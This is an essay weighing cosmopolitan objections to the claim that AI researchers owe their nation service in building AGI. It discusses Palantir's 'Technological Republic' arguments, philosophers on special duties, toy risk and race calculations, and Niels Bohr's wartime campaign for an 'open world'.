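# Cosmopolitan objections to treating AGI development as service owed to one nation

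## The claim that engineers owe their nation service, and its extension to AGI

Some writers hold that engineers owe their country help with its defence, and that this duty extends to researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their opponents reply that it does not, because AGI would have decisive effects on everyone alive, not only the citizens of one state. The dispute rests on an old question in moral philosophy about how much more a person owes to compatriots than to strangers. That question became a practical one for AI researchers once people in and around the US government began calling for a state-led AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

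Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many people in the field expect AGI to lead to superintelligence fairly quickly, because AGI could do AI research. Claims about how much is at stake usually depend on that expectation.

Cosmopolitanism is the view that everyone deserves equal moral concern, whatever their citizenship. It is in tension with special duties, which a person owes to particular people because of a relationship with them, such as friends, family, anyone they have made a promise to, and perhaps fellow citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts these with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. For example, anyone who knows that a stranger's drink is poisoned has a natural duty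 to warn her, while only someone who promised to remind her that she has given up alcohol for Lent has a special duty to do so.

A cosmopolitan can still accept special duties. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that people do more good overall when each looks after those close by, so even an impartial morality requires it. A duty derived this way lapses whenever its holder could do more good by ignoring it. Other philosophers hold that shared citizenship itself creates duties, which a person must balance against what justice requires towards foreigners. An objection to building AGI for one nation can start from either view.

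### The service argument

The best-known recent version of the claim about engineers comes from Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Karp is chief executive of Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to defence and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska runs its corporate affairs. A 22-point digest of the book, Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief*, followed on the company's X account in April 2026 and drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

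1. Silicon Valley owes a debt to the country that made its rise possible.
2. That country needs defending, against rivals who will build AI weapons of their own.
3. Software engineers have skills that its defence requires and that few other people have.
4. Engineers must therefore take part in defending it.

Karp and Zamiska argue from history that engineers owe the nation a debt. From the 1940s the federal government supported research that led to new drugs, rockets, satellites and the forerunners of AI. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made the first personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA spy satellites, and for a time after the Second World War all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in the heart of Silicon Valley. In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, Dessauer (2025) adds that government agencies helped to build the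 internet, GPS, search engines and self-driving cars. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a newspaper essay that anticipates the book, Karp (2023) says that besides money, the founders' success depended on the state's "protections and underlying social fabric".

This is good evidence that an industry profited from public spending. It is weaker evidence about what a particular engineer owes, or in what coin. The Navy bought those missiles, and a completed sale leaves neither side in debt. Research grants make a better case, but citizens ordinarily repay public spending through taxes, and the argument needs a reason why engineers should repay it in work. (Palantir is an awkward example here. As Gioino (2026), in *Palantir wants to bring back the draft*, reported, the company paid no federal income tax on $1.5 billion of US income in 2025, thanks to a deduction for research expenses. That doesn't refute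 the debt. It does show that there is more than one way of paying it, or of not paying it.)

The case for defence rests on claims about rivals and deterrence. Palantir asserts that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military AI, and that the only open question is therefore who builds AI weapons and for what purpose. Karp and Zamiska also credit American military supremacy with helping to preserve nearly a century without war between great powers, and they expect AI to take over the deterrent role of nuclear weapons. This argument is no longer purely national, because if American arms have kept a peace that benefits billions of people elsewhere, an engineer who serves the United States serves them too. The main reply to cosmopolitans builds on this reasoning, holding that a good outcome for humanity depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

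Karp and Zamiska complain that the generation best placed to build AI weapons is also the most hesitant to do so. This hesitation matters because few people can write targeting software, so the state cannot easily replace an engineer who refuses.

Tanner Greer shares the book's worry about engineers with no national loyalty, but he objects in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes* that Karp and Zamiska call for a return to national values without saying which ones. That leaves the terms of the duty unclear. A duty to serve a country because it is free lasts only as long as the country stays free, whereas a duty to repay past benefits seems to hold either way.

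### What the duty could rest on

The word "debt" covers several different reasons for serving, and the cosmopolitan objection applies differently to each. Philosophers have mostly sorted these reasons while asking the narrower question of why anyone should obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces several of them to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates, sentenced to death, explains to a friend why he will not escape from Athens.

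The most natural reading of "debt" is a debt of gratitude. An engineer who could earn a doctorate only because of a federal grant owes something in return for that benefit. But gratitude rarely determines what the beneficiary must give, and nobody may repay a benefactor by harming a third party. A cosmopolitan will say that an engineer who hands one government control over AGI repays that government by harming people in other countries.

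Another argument appeals to fair play, the principle that people who benefit from a joint effort should do their share of it. Socrates argues this way when he suggests that escaping would take advantage of fellow citizens who obey. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, George Klosko holds that safety and security are so important that merely receiving them creates the duty. Karp and Zamiska make the same appeal when they describe engineers who live under the American security umbrella "but are responsible for none of its costs". However, participants in a joint effort owe this duty to one another, and foreigners who would bear the risks of AGI never joined this one.

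Membership in a nation may itself create duties, even without a benefit or an agreement. A daughter owes her parents care because she is their daughter, and perhaps an American owes other Americans something because they are Americans. This argument is the hardest for cosmopolitans to answer, since it is meant to justify favouring one's own. They have to reply that the limits of partiality depend on the decision. A mother may spend her money on her own child's schooling, but she may not favour that child as a judge in court. The argument also fits the AI industry rather badly. Greer calls the technology sector "immigrant-heavy", and a researcher who grew up in Toronto or Chennai may belong to more than one national community, or feel that she does.

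Finally, democratic authority binds people to decisions they had a vote in. A voter who opposed a war still has to pay the taxes that fund it. Palantir comes close to this argument in its seventh point, that the country can keep debating whether to use force abroad, but engineers should build a better rifle, or better software, when a Marine asks for it. Neither the digest nor the book's opening chapter develops the idea, so the fuller version is a reconstruction. That version has a clear problem when applied to AGI, because most of the people whose lives AGI would change have no vote in American elections.

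Even if one of these grounds holds, obeying the law is different from volunteering to serve. The title of *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* marks the distinction, and the service argument needs an obligation of participation. An engineer who writes shopping software and pays her taxes breaks no law. Philosophers have not even settled why citizens must obey the law, which demands much less of engineers than giving their working lives to defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that of the many accounts of this duty to obey, "none now commands widespread assent".

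### From defence work to AGI

So far the argument concerns defence in general. Karp and Zamiska do discuss AGI, which they define as a computing intellect that could rival the human mind in abstract reasoning and problem-solving, and they worry that the companies building towards it will refuse to let the military use the results. Yet the new Manhattan Project that they call for is narrower. In the passage that The Nation (2025) quotes, its aim is "exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield", by which they mean targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. A duty to write drone software is not yet a duty to build AGI. To get there the argument needs two further steps:

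5. AGI is chiefly a military asset.
6. Building AGI for the state therefore counts as defending the country.

Several writers supply something close to them. Peter Thiel, another founder of Palantir, attacked Google for its AI research in China. As Quillette (2025) recounts his reasoning, China's policy of "civil-military fusion" obliges anyone who does research there to share it with the army, so Google was helping a rival in an arms race. In 2023 Karp took reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed "sparks" of AGI to mean that an arms race had begun. He compared the moment to 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and treats superintelligence as a secured national undertaking that should quickly feed new capabilities into offensive operations against rival projects.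 In November 2024 a US commission on economic and security relations with China had already recommended a centralised effort to mobilise public and private talent, as CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* records. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the duty directly to AGI researchers.

The most pointed version comes from Torenberg (2026), an investor, who wrote *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* during a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, an AI company, over the military's access to its models. He imagines that in 1945 a private company has the atomic bomb. Its board offers President Truman a bomb that disarms itself whenever it detects a city, and keeps unrestricted bombs for itself. If AI is a weapon on that scale, Torenberg argues, then anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves the power, and until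 they do, "America is all we have." He grants the cosmopolitan's starting point, that the technology "will define humanity's fate". His argument concerns who should command such a weapon once it exists. It does not establish a duty to build one, and he calls it entirely reasonable to wish that superhuman AI had never been invented.

AGI as ordinarily defined would do most intellectual work, and most intellectual work is civilian, which suggests that AGI is not chiefly a military asset. Karp himself wrote that AI research could revolutionise "everything from military operations to medicine". A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that AGI would decide the military balance, whatever else it did. That is much easier to believe, and it is enough to make AGI research a contribution to national defence. But the researcher would be building many other things besides a weapon, and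 a duty to help with defence does not determine who should control them.

### How strong a duty, and what the objection leaves alone

"Engineers should serve" can mean that researchers may build AGI for their nation, that they ought to, or that the state may make them. Karp and Zamiska argue that engineers ought to serve. Greer restates their view as saying that the nation should demand loyalty from those who prosper from it, and that they should give that loyalty freely. In a review on the University of Technology Sydney website, Noel Castree criticizes Karp and Zamiska's book for relying on technology executives to change their minds voluntarily, when only government regulation is likely to move them.

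Palantir comes close to endorsing compulsion in its sixth point, which calls national service a universal duty and suggests moving away from an all-volunteer force. That proposal concerns who fights the next war and does not cover AI laboratories. Neither does the change in US law that Gioino described in April 2026, which requires the government to begin automatically registering eligible men aged 18 to 26 on 18 December. Registration produces a list of names in case the country revives the draft, and the last draft call was in 1972. Nobody quoted so far proposes conscripting AGI researchers. Torenberg's argument does lean towards compelling companies, because if the government should decide how a superweapon is used, it can hardly let a supplier veto that decision.

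The grounds for claiming that engineers owe their nation service differ in how strong a duty they can support. Gratitude can show at most that engineers ought to serve, because few people think that a state may enforce gratitude. Fair play and democratic authority can support compulsion, and governments rely on both to defend taxes and conscription.

Cosmopolitans ordinarily deny that citizenship gives researchers a duty to build AGI for their state. They can still accept that researchers may do so, for instance if the researchers judge that a national project would turn out best for everyone. The stricter claim that researchers may not do so even then needs a stronger argument about the harm a national project would do to outsiders.

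A cosmopolitan can object to building AGI for one nation without being a pacifist. When Microsoft employees protested against an army contract in 2019, they wrote, in words that Karp quotes, "We did not sign up to develop weapons". Google employees had objected a year earlier to military surveillance and its potentially lethal results. Those complaints were about weapons and their uses, and the Microsoft one would apply even to a rifle. A cosmopolitan can build rifles and accept the service argument in full for air defence, secure communications or the protection of power grids, and still hold that the argument does not extend to AGI. Her objection applies to companies as well as governments, so it would also cover a firm that built AGI for its shareholders alone. Several AI companies have publicly pledged to benefit all of humanity.

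## The argument that AGI's stakes change whom researchers answer to

The cosmopolitan objects to treating work on a national AGI project as a duty. Such a project is an effort to build AGI that one government directs or controls, whether or not companies remain private. No single author has set out her whole case, so what follows is a reconstruction from premises that different writers hold:

1. A duty to one's country has limits, and what a person owes to foreigners sets some of them.
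2. People owe it to foreigners not to expose them to grave danger, or impose a government on them, without giving them a say.
3. AGI would put everyone alive at risk and could settle everyone's future.
4. Foreigners have no vote in a national AGI project.
5. A duty of national service therefore cannot justify building AGI for one state.

The conclusion rules out only one reason for joining a national project, which is that a researcher owes it to her country.

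### What people owe to foreigners

Some defenders of national duty also state its limits clearly. David Miller, in *And Who is My Neighbour?*, thinks that shared memories and the will to go on living together make a nation a real community. When war threatens its existence, he says, its members owe one another a great deal. But he also thinks everyone has duties to human beings everywhere, mainly not to harm them. The harms he lists include killing and injuring people, stealing their natural resources, destroying the environment they depend on, and imposing political authority on them without their consent. A state that used AGI to dictate terms to all the others would violate duties that Miller accepts even as a defender of national loyalty.

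The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argued that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. He used international law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. A government may dam a river wholly inside its territory even if this harms citizens downstream, but it may not do this to foreigners when the river crosses a border. It may let factory fumes drift over its own people but not over its neighbours. His example closest to AGI, given in a footnote, concerns nuclear power. American law at the time capped the liability of civilian reactor operators at $560 million. Goodin wrote that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and spread pollution to Canada, international law would not have recognised that cap for Canadian victims. Americans could accept the risk with capped compensation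 for themselves, but not on behalf of Canadians.

One explanation for why the rule should be stricter for foreigners treats a nation as a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept some harms because they share in the gains. Foreigners have no share, so the club is not allowed to impose harms on them. This is close to the fair-play version of the service argument, so the reasoning that obliges members to contribute also forbids them to impose risks on non-members.

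Goodin rejected the club model because such a club would expel citizens too severely disabled to contribute. Like Sidgwick, he roughly saw national duties as everybody's general duties, shared out for efficiency. If hundreds of people on a beach all swim out to one drowning man, they get in each other's way and more people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Governments look after their own citizens for much the same reason. Such duties can lapse, and Goodin concluded that putting compatriots first is often wrong in the present world.

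In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, Martha Nussbaum (1994) asks people to give their first allegiance to humanity. She admires a landlord in a Rabindranath Tagore novel who is willing to serve his country but adds, "my worship I reserve for Right which is far greater than my country." She still approves of special care for one's own. She argues that parents don't really believe their children matter more than other people's. They do give their own children more love, and this is good because children in general do better that way.

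Many people will find this account of loyalty too thin. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Samuel Scheffler (1994) described the ordinary belief that belonging to a family or a community creates duties by itself, and that these often take priority over what we owe to strangers. He also noted a more controversial belief, that a duty to someone close can justify harming someone else. A father might be allowed to violate a stranger's property rights to get his child something she badly needs, though not to get the same thing for another stranger. If that permission extended to nations, patriots could impose more on foreigners than Goodin's examples suggest. But Scheffler illustrated it with a brother and a child, and he observed that people who are sure of their duties to family often resist the idea that compatriots have such duties at all.

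Where the limit lies is contested. *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots* (2005) would set it fairly tight, because the duty to fight poverty and gross inequality abroad restricts what members of a nation owe one another. Outsiders who make this kind of complaint object to missing out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, they ask why other people should get more benefits just because they happen to stand in a special relationship. The complaint about AGI is more serious, because outsiders may lose what they already have.

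### Who shares the benefits and the risks

AGI would endanger everyone if its builders lost control of it, or if somebody used it to make a weapon that spreads. It would settle everyone's future if it led to lock-in, in which AI makes a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, practically permanent. A sceptic can reject both forecasts, but supporters of a national AGI project cannot easily do so, because they usually rely on the same forecasts to argue for the project. Torenberg, for instance, defends government control of the technology partly because so much depends on it.

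Their better reply is that high stakes include high benefits. If AGI cures diseases, it may cure them everywhere, and a researcher who helps her own country build it early helps everyone else too. A small calculation shows how much depends on this.

Suppose a nation has 4% of the world's N people, roughly the American share. Releasing an AGI system early would give each of its citizens a benefit b but carry a 1% chance of a loss L to every person on Earth.

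Someone who counts only citizens compares a total benefit of 0.04N × b with an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.04N × L. The number of citizens cancels, so release is worthwhile if b is greater than 0.01L. Someone who counts everyone compares the same benefit with an expected loss of 0.01 × N × L. For her, release is worthwhile only if b is greater than 0.25L, a threshold 25 times as high. If everyone on Earth receives b, the population cancels and her threshold drops to 0.01L.

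| Who receives the benefit | Threshold counting only citizens | Threshold counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens receive b, foreigners nothing | 0.01L | 0.25L |
| Citizens receive b, foreigners a tenth of b | 0.01L | about 0.074L |
| Everyone receives b | 0.01L | 0.01L |

If a release has b = 0.1L and its benefit stays at home, it passes the national test by a factor of ten and clearly fails the global one. Multiplying both b and L by a million changes neither result. The disagreement is therefore about who shares the benefits and risks, and the size of the stakes alone cannot settle it. A cosmopolitan who argues only that AGI is enormously important leaves out how those benefits and risks are shared, which is the most important part of her argument.

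A patriot can still give foreigners some weight, counting a compatriot w times as much as a foreigner. When the benefit stays at home, the threshold becomes 0.01L × (1 + 24/w). This is 0.25L again when w is 1, but 0.09L when w is 3, so the release at 0.1L now passes. That should worry a cosmopolitan, since many decent people would count a compatriot three times as much as a foreigner when deciding where to send money.

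She has to answer that such weights apply to helping people, not to endangering them. A mother may spend more on her own child, but she may not count the neighbour's child as a third of a person when she decides how fast to drive. Goodin's examples of fumes and rivers give this distinction some support. Under the law he cites, a state may favour its own people when it hands out help, but it may not discount the damage it sends across the border.

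The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that a rival would release its own system if this nation held back, with a 2% chance of the same loss, and that releasing first would stop the rival. Releasing first would then halve the danger to everyone and pass both tests for any positive b. This is a simple version of the democracies-first reply, which depends on facts about racing that moral philosophy cannot supply.

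A less demanding way to bring the two tests together is to share the benefits. Miller gives cosmopolitans some support here. Following Cicero, he thinks people should let others have what they can give at almost no loss to themselves, such as a light from their fire, and he applies this to scientific and technical advances. He thinks a country that withheld them merely to preserve its relative advantage would be behaving illiberally. But the duty applies only when sharing involves almost no loss. Supporters of a national AGI project want relative advantage over a military rival, and they will say that giving it up would be a great loss.

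### Foreigners without a vote

Democratic theorists often appeal to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *AI belongs to humanity, not superpowers*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who co-founded the company Sentient, applies a similar principle to AI. The author argues that because AI affects everyone, its development and governance should reflect everyone who has a stake in it.

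The principle is too broad as it stands. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Argentina suffer, but few people conclude that Argentines should vote on American monetary policy. The cosmopolitan needs a narrower version that covers only certain effects, such as a real chance of death or subjection to someone else's rule. Miller's duty not to impose political authority without consent supports part of this narrower version. A system that gave one government lasting power over everybody else would breach that duty, however well the government behaved afterwards.

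Goodin also supposed, in a footnote, that a country may deny foreign residents the vote because they can take part in politics at home, where their own government will speak for them. He inferred that states that want to press only their own citizens' claims must make sure that everyone has a competent protector, just as bathers who want to swim undisturbed must appoint a lifeguard. Goodin had refugees in mind, but the same condition could apply to people who have a government. If a neighbouring country pollutes an Indonesian's air, her government can protest, retaliate or sue. If another state had superintelligence, her government might have no means of protecting her, and she would be in much the same position as a refugee. On Goodin's reasoning, nobody could then press a purely national claim against her.

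Supporters of a national project can point out that requiring a vote sets a demanding standard. Many foreigners have no real vote at home, and an international body in which governments cast the votes would give a Chinese dissident no more influence than she has now. Even American voters would have little control over a classified programme. Nobody outside a private laboratory votes on what it builds, so the lack of a vote is an equally strong objection to leaving AGI to companies.

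These are good points against any particular remedy, but they don't show that the people at risk have no claim. That claim may also be satisfied by less than a vote. A country that accepted foreign inspectors, let other governments block a dangerous release and promised compensation for harm would have given outsiders some say. But it could not settle the matter among its own 4% and call the result democratic for everyone.

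### Whether the duty disappears or loses

If the danger to outsiders is enough to stop a researcher from joining, her duty to her country may have been outweighed, or she may never have had one in this case. The same distinction applies to promises. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to save a drowning child had a duty to be at lunch and owes the friend an explanation, whereas someone who promised to commit a murder never had a duty to do it and owes the other party nothing.

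Arash Abizadeh and Pablo Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, suggest that a relationship creates no duties between its members if its very purpose is immoral, but does create them if it only happens to conflict with the needs of outsiders. Members must then weigh those duties against what they owe to the outsiders. Abizadeh and Gilabert give the example of a rich person whose special relationship with another rich person leads her to neglect somebody in life-threatening poverty. Her duty to her rich associate is real, but the poor person's claim may well outweigh it.

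Citizenship isn't a conspiracy against foreigners, so by this test the stakes of AGI outweigh a researcher's duty to her country but don't cancel it. A project that aimed to subdue other nations would be different. Supporters of *America's Superintelligence Project* will say its planned operations against rivals are defensive. If they are wrong, its researchers owe the project no loyalty, though they still owe their country other things.

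The distinction has practical consequences. A duty outweighed by a danger can become decisive again if the danger shrinks. If engineers cut the chance of disaster in the example from 1% to 0.01%, the threshold for someone who counts everyone falls from 0.25L to 0.0025L, and a researcher who rightly refused last year might have reason to join. Making a project of conquest safer to operate would not change her reasons in the same way. A researcher whose duty is outweighed also still owes her country something, so she might refuse to build AGI but offer to secure hospitals against cyberattack.

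Abizadeh and Gilabert name three things to consider when weighing a special duty against duties to outsiders: how important the bond is, how badly off the outsider would be, and whether favouring an associate means harming the outsider or only failing to help. They think that some special duties have no force against the duty not to harm. Applied strictly to risk, that view would rule out international flights, because every airliner that crosses a border puts somebody abroad in slight danger. People must therefore be allowed to impose some level of risk on each other, but there is no agreed figure for AGI.

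Pandemics and climate change are a useful check on the argument, because both threaten people everywhere and neither has ended anyone's duties to her own country. Nussbaum writes that "the air does not obey national boundaries" and concludes that ecology needs global planning, but she doesn't tell anyone to stop paying national taxes. One reason national duties remain is that national service and the global good mostly coincide. A nurse who vaccinates her compatriots protects foreigners as well, and Goodin's division of labour explains why she should start with the people nearest to her. Another is that no single country determines the climate for everyone else, though some do far more damage than others.

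These problems have changed what the duty requires. A virologist may owe her country help in developing a vaccine, but not in making a virus spread more easily, even if a ministry asks, because that work would itself create a danger for everyone. The cosmopolitan argument depends on AGI research resembling the second job. It does if the research creates the danger and one state could decide the outcome for all. It looks more like the first if AGI is coming anyway and the national project mainly builds protection against it.

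*Enlightened patriotism*, a reply to Nussbaum in Boston Review, argues that people need not choose between internationalism and a morally informed patriotism, since the world needs both. That seems right for vaccines. The reply also mentions the international executive who regards himself as the ultimate cosmopolitan, a fair warning to anyone who assumes that a company claiming to work for humanity must be less selfish than a government.

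### The duty of Chinese researchers

Karp and Zamiska's argument applies equally to an engineer in Hangzhou, whose country also paid for science, has armed rivals and needs her scarce skills. If an American has a duty to take part for these reasons, she seems to have one too.

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, can each race to AGI or hold back. The invented scores below measure how well each outcome serves each country's own people, with A's score first.

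| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B. Researchers who faithfully serve their own nations therefore produce a race that gives each country 2, when both could have had 3, even though nobody has shirked or acted out of greed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a morality with this property collectively self-defeating, because when everyone follows it successfully, everyone does worse by its own standard.

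But the race is not inevitable. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back, each can inspect the other, and a country that breaks the agreement alone incurs a penalty of 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now stable, since a country that abandons it drops from 3 to 2. A race is also stable, because a country that holds back while the other races gets only 1. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A shared danger can have the same effect as a penalty. If we subtract 2 from both scores in the first table whenever either country races, to represent the chance that an AGI built in haste escapes control, joint restraint becomes stable there too.

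A purely patriotic researcher ought to act differently in the two situations. She serves her country by racing in the first, but in the second she may serve it better by designing inspections that a suspicious rival would trust. So even someone who fully accepts a duty of national service has to know which situation she is in before she can conclude that she should build AGI.

### The reply that only legitimate states have a claim

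Defenders of the service argument can deny that the two engineers are in the same position. They may say that only a legitimate state can claim its citizens' service, and that a dictatorship isn't legitimate because it doesn't answer to its people. The American, as a citizen of a democracy, would then have a duty that the engineer in Hangzhou lacks. They can add that the tables treat the two winners as interchangeable, when people in third countries might have good reason to prefer one.

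How well this reply works depends on the source of the duty. If the duty comes from democratic authority, legitimacy is essential and the reply succeeds. But Karp and Zamiska write mainly about debt, and Miller about shared memories and a will to live together, none of which requires free elections. On Miller's account, the engineer in Hangzhou has duties to other Chinese people, although she might reasonably decide to fulfil them by opposing their government.

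The reply also does nothing to stop the race. The first table shows what happens when both sides race, and the outcome is the same whether Chinese researchers have a real duty, think they have one, or only need the salary.

The asymmetry does not hold among democracies either. France, India, Japan and South Korea all hold elections, and their researchers would owe service to their own countries. A defender who wants them all to support an American project needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that it would be best for everybody. That may be true, but it is a claim about the good of humanity rather than about a debt to one nation.

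Winning an election, in any case, doesn't give a government permission to gamble with the lives of the other 96%.

### The debt owed to the world

*A Republic, If You Can Build It* is a reply to Palantir's digest by someone whose company makes robots for cleaning pavements and clearing snow. It agrees that Silicon Valley owes a debt, but argues that the debt is "to the world that made its rise possible" rather than to one country, and that Silicon Valley should repay it by providing public goods such as clean water, schools and power grids.

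For AI the change is easy to defend. Much of the industry's talent comes from abroad. The TechRadar article claims that immigrants founded or co-founded 55% of American start-ups worth a billion dollars or more, and that international researchers contribute to 76% of patents at top American universities. It gives no source for either figure, and both cover far more than AI, so they are weak evidence about who built any particular model. The hardware is international too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needed engineers from Taiwan even for its factories in Arizona. Language models also learn from text written by people all over the world, most of whom never expected a machine to read it.

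Anyone who doubts that AI developers owe a debt to their nation should be equally sceptical that they owe one to contributors abroad. Nvidia pays TSMC for its chips, and laboratories pay foreign-born researchers very well, so nothing more may be owed to either. The writers whose work was used to train the models have a stronger claim, because most of them sold nothing to an AI company and received nothing from one. If benefiting from other people's work without paying creates a debt, then AI developers owe one to a very large number of people in nearly every country. It is harder to say what would repay it. A share of the benefits seems a natural answer, and a promise not to endanger these people seems like the least they could expect.

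If public support creates a duty to repay the nation in defence work, a researcher in San Francisco who took her first degree at a public university in Beijing has that duty to China, because the Chinese state gave her an expensive education. American laboratories should then expect many of their staff to feel obliged to go home. A defender can answer that she became an American, or chose to live among Americans, and that this choice counts for more than who paid for her schooling. That may well be right, but it bases the duty on membership rather than debt. Nussbaum asked why Americans should think of people from China as their fellows when those people live in the United States but not when they live in China. If the researcher has a sister in Beijing, an AGI that escaped control would threaten them both.

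## Niels Bohr's appeal for an open world, 1944 to 1950

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr helped two foreign governments build the atomic bomb while trying to persuade their leaders not to keep it to themselves. He had friends in Moscow as well as in Britain and America, and he thought the bomb would endanger everybody, whoever built it first. He shared many of the worries behind the cosmopolitan objection, yet he worked on the project until the summer of 1945.

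Since 1921 Bohr had run an institute in Copenhagen where physicists from many countries worked together. Early in 1943, as Aaserud recounts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (2006), the British secretly invited him to join their wartime research. He refused because he did not believe anyone could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. That September he had to flee the German occupation, along with thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent. He crossed to Sweden in a small boat, and the Royal Air Force flew him on to Britain in the bomb bay of an unarmed Mosquito. J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that the air force's headgear did not fit Bohr's large head and that he passed out on the way.

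In London Bohr learned how far the bomb project had got. He joined the British team and went to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists were designing the weapon. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, credits him with settling a dispute there over the part of the implosion bomb that supplies the first neutrons. Bohr was not a citizen of Britain or the United States, so he had no citizen's duty to serve either country. He may have owed Britain something for his rescue, and he certainly wanted Hitler beaten.

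### Two meetings and a misunderstanding

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb before they used it, and to begin talks on its international control. He pursued this privately. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, sympathised but would not back him officially. In Washington Bohr confided in Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to President Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to the president and then encouraged Bohr to tell Winston Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the matter.

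Churchill met Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. Churchill spent much of the meeting bickering with his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr, who usually spoke in a whisper, could hardly explain himself. Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August. He had received a long memorandum from Bohr and promised to raise its ideas with Churchill.

The two leaders discussed Bohr's proposal in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short record of their decisions. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the project, whose British code name was Tube Alloys. They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan and that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure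 he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians." Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes."

According to Oppenheimer, Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected a proposal Bohr never made, which was to tell the world about the bomb. Bohr wanted Roosevelt or an envoy to talk to Stalin in confidence, with a public announcement only once the governments had reached some understanding. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime science, also misunderstood him. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a White House meeting held three days after the one at Hyde Park. Bush came away believing that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and let the British and Americans use it to police the peace, which is close to the opposite of Bohr's view.

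The suspicion of disloyalty had equally little behind it. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow, and Bohr drafted his polite refusal with the British Secret Service. Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, both saw little danger of his being indiscreet, as Bush reported in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). (The leaders kept their own decision so secret that after Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of it. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent him a photograph.)

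### The argument in the memoranda

Bohr told this story himself, leaving out the quarrels, in an open letter of 9 June 1950. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, quoted at length from memoranda of July 1944, March 1945 and May 1948. His sentences are long and cautious, and Oppenheimer remarked that even wise men had failed to follow him. His reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Other nations will catch up, because bomb materials will become easier to make.
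2. A temporary lead is worth less than a lasting common danger.
3. Only openness about science, industry and military preparations can prevent a race in secret.
4. The side that is ahead should offer this openness first.
5. It should make the offer early, because an offer that arrives once the weapon is ready looks like coercion.
6. Openness must come before agreement on detailed controls.
7. The offer is worth making even to a government that will refuse, because refusing exposes it.

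Bohr added the last two steps in 1948, after talks at the United Nations had failed. By then he was asking for what he called an open world, in which nations give one another free access to information, including information about military preparations.

Bohr's forecast in the first step was good. He told Roosevelt that the enterprise, though immense, had proved "far smaller than might have been anticipated", and by March 1945 he expected that any large industrial nation could soon copy it. Bush and his colleague James Conant advised Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

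The second step is to compare the value of a lead with the harm of an arms race. Suppose a lead is worth a per year for T years, and an arms race harms the leader by m per year for H years. Suppose also that offering openness sacrifices the whole lead but has a probability p of preventing the race. The offer is then worth making if p × m × H is greater than a × T. If the lead lasts four years, the danger lasts a hundred, and a year of danger is as bad as a year of leading is good, p only has to exceed 4%. Bohr's proposal for the first talks would also have sacrificed less than this calculation assumes. He wanted governments only to ask what each would do if the known possibilities of atomic physics came true, which did not require handing over a design.

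Secrecy matters at the third step of the argument because a ban that nobody can check benefits whoever cheats. Bohr wanted every major technical enterprise, civilian as well as military, open to international control. He conceded that governments would hardly consider this without "a compensating guarantee of common security", so he proposed that they accept openness in exchange for that guarantee.

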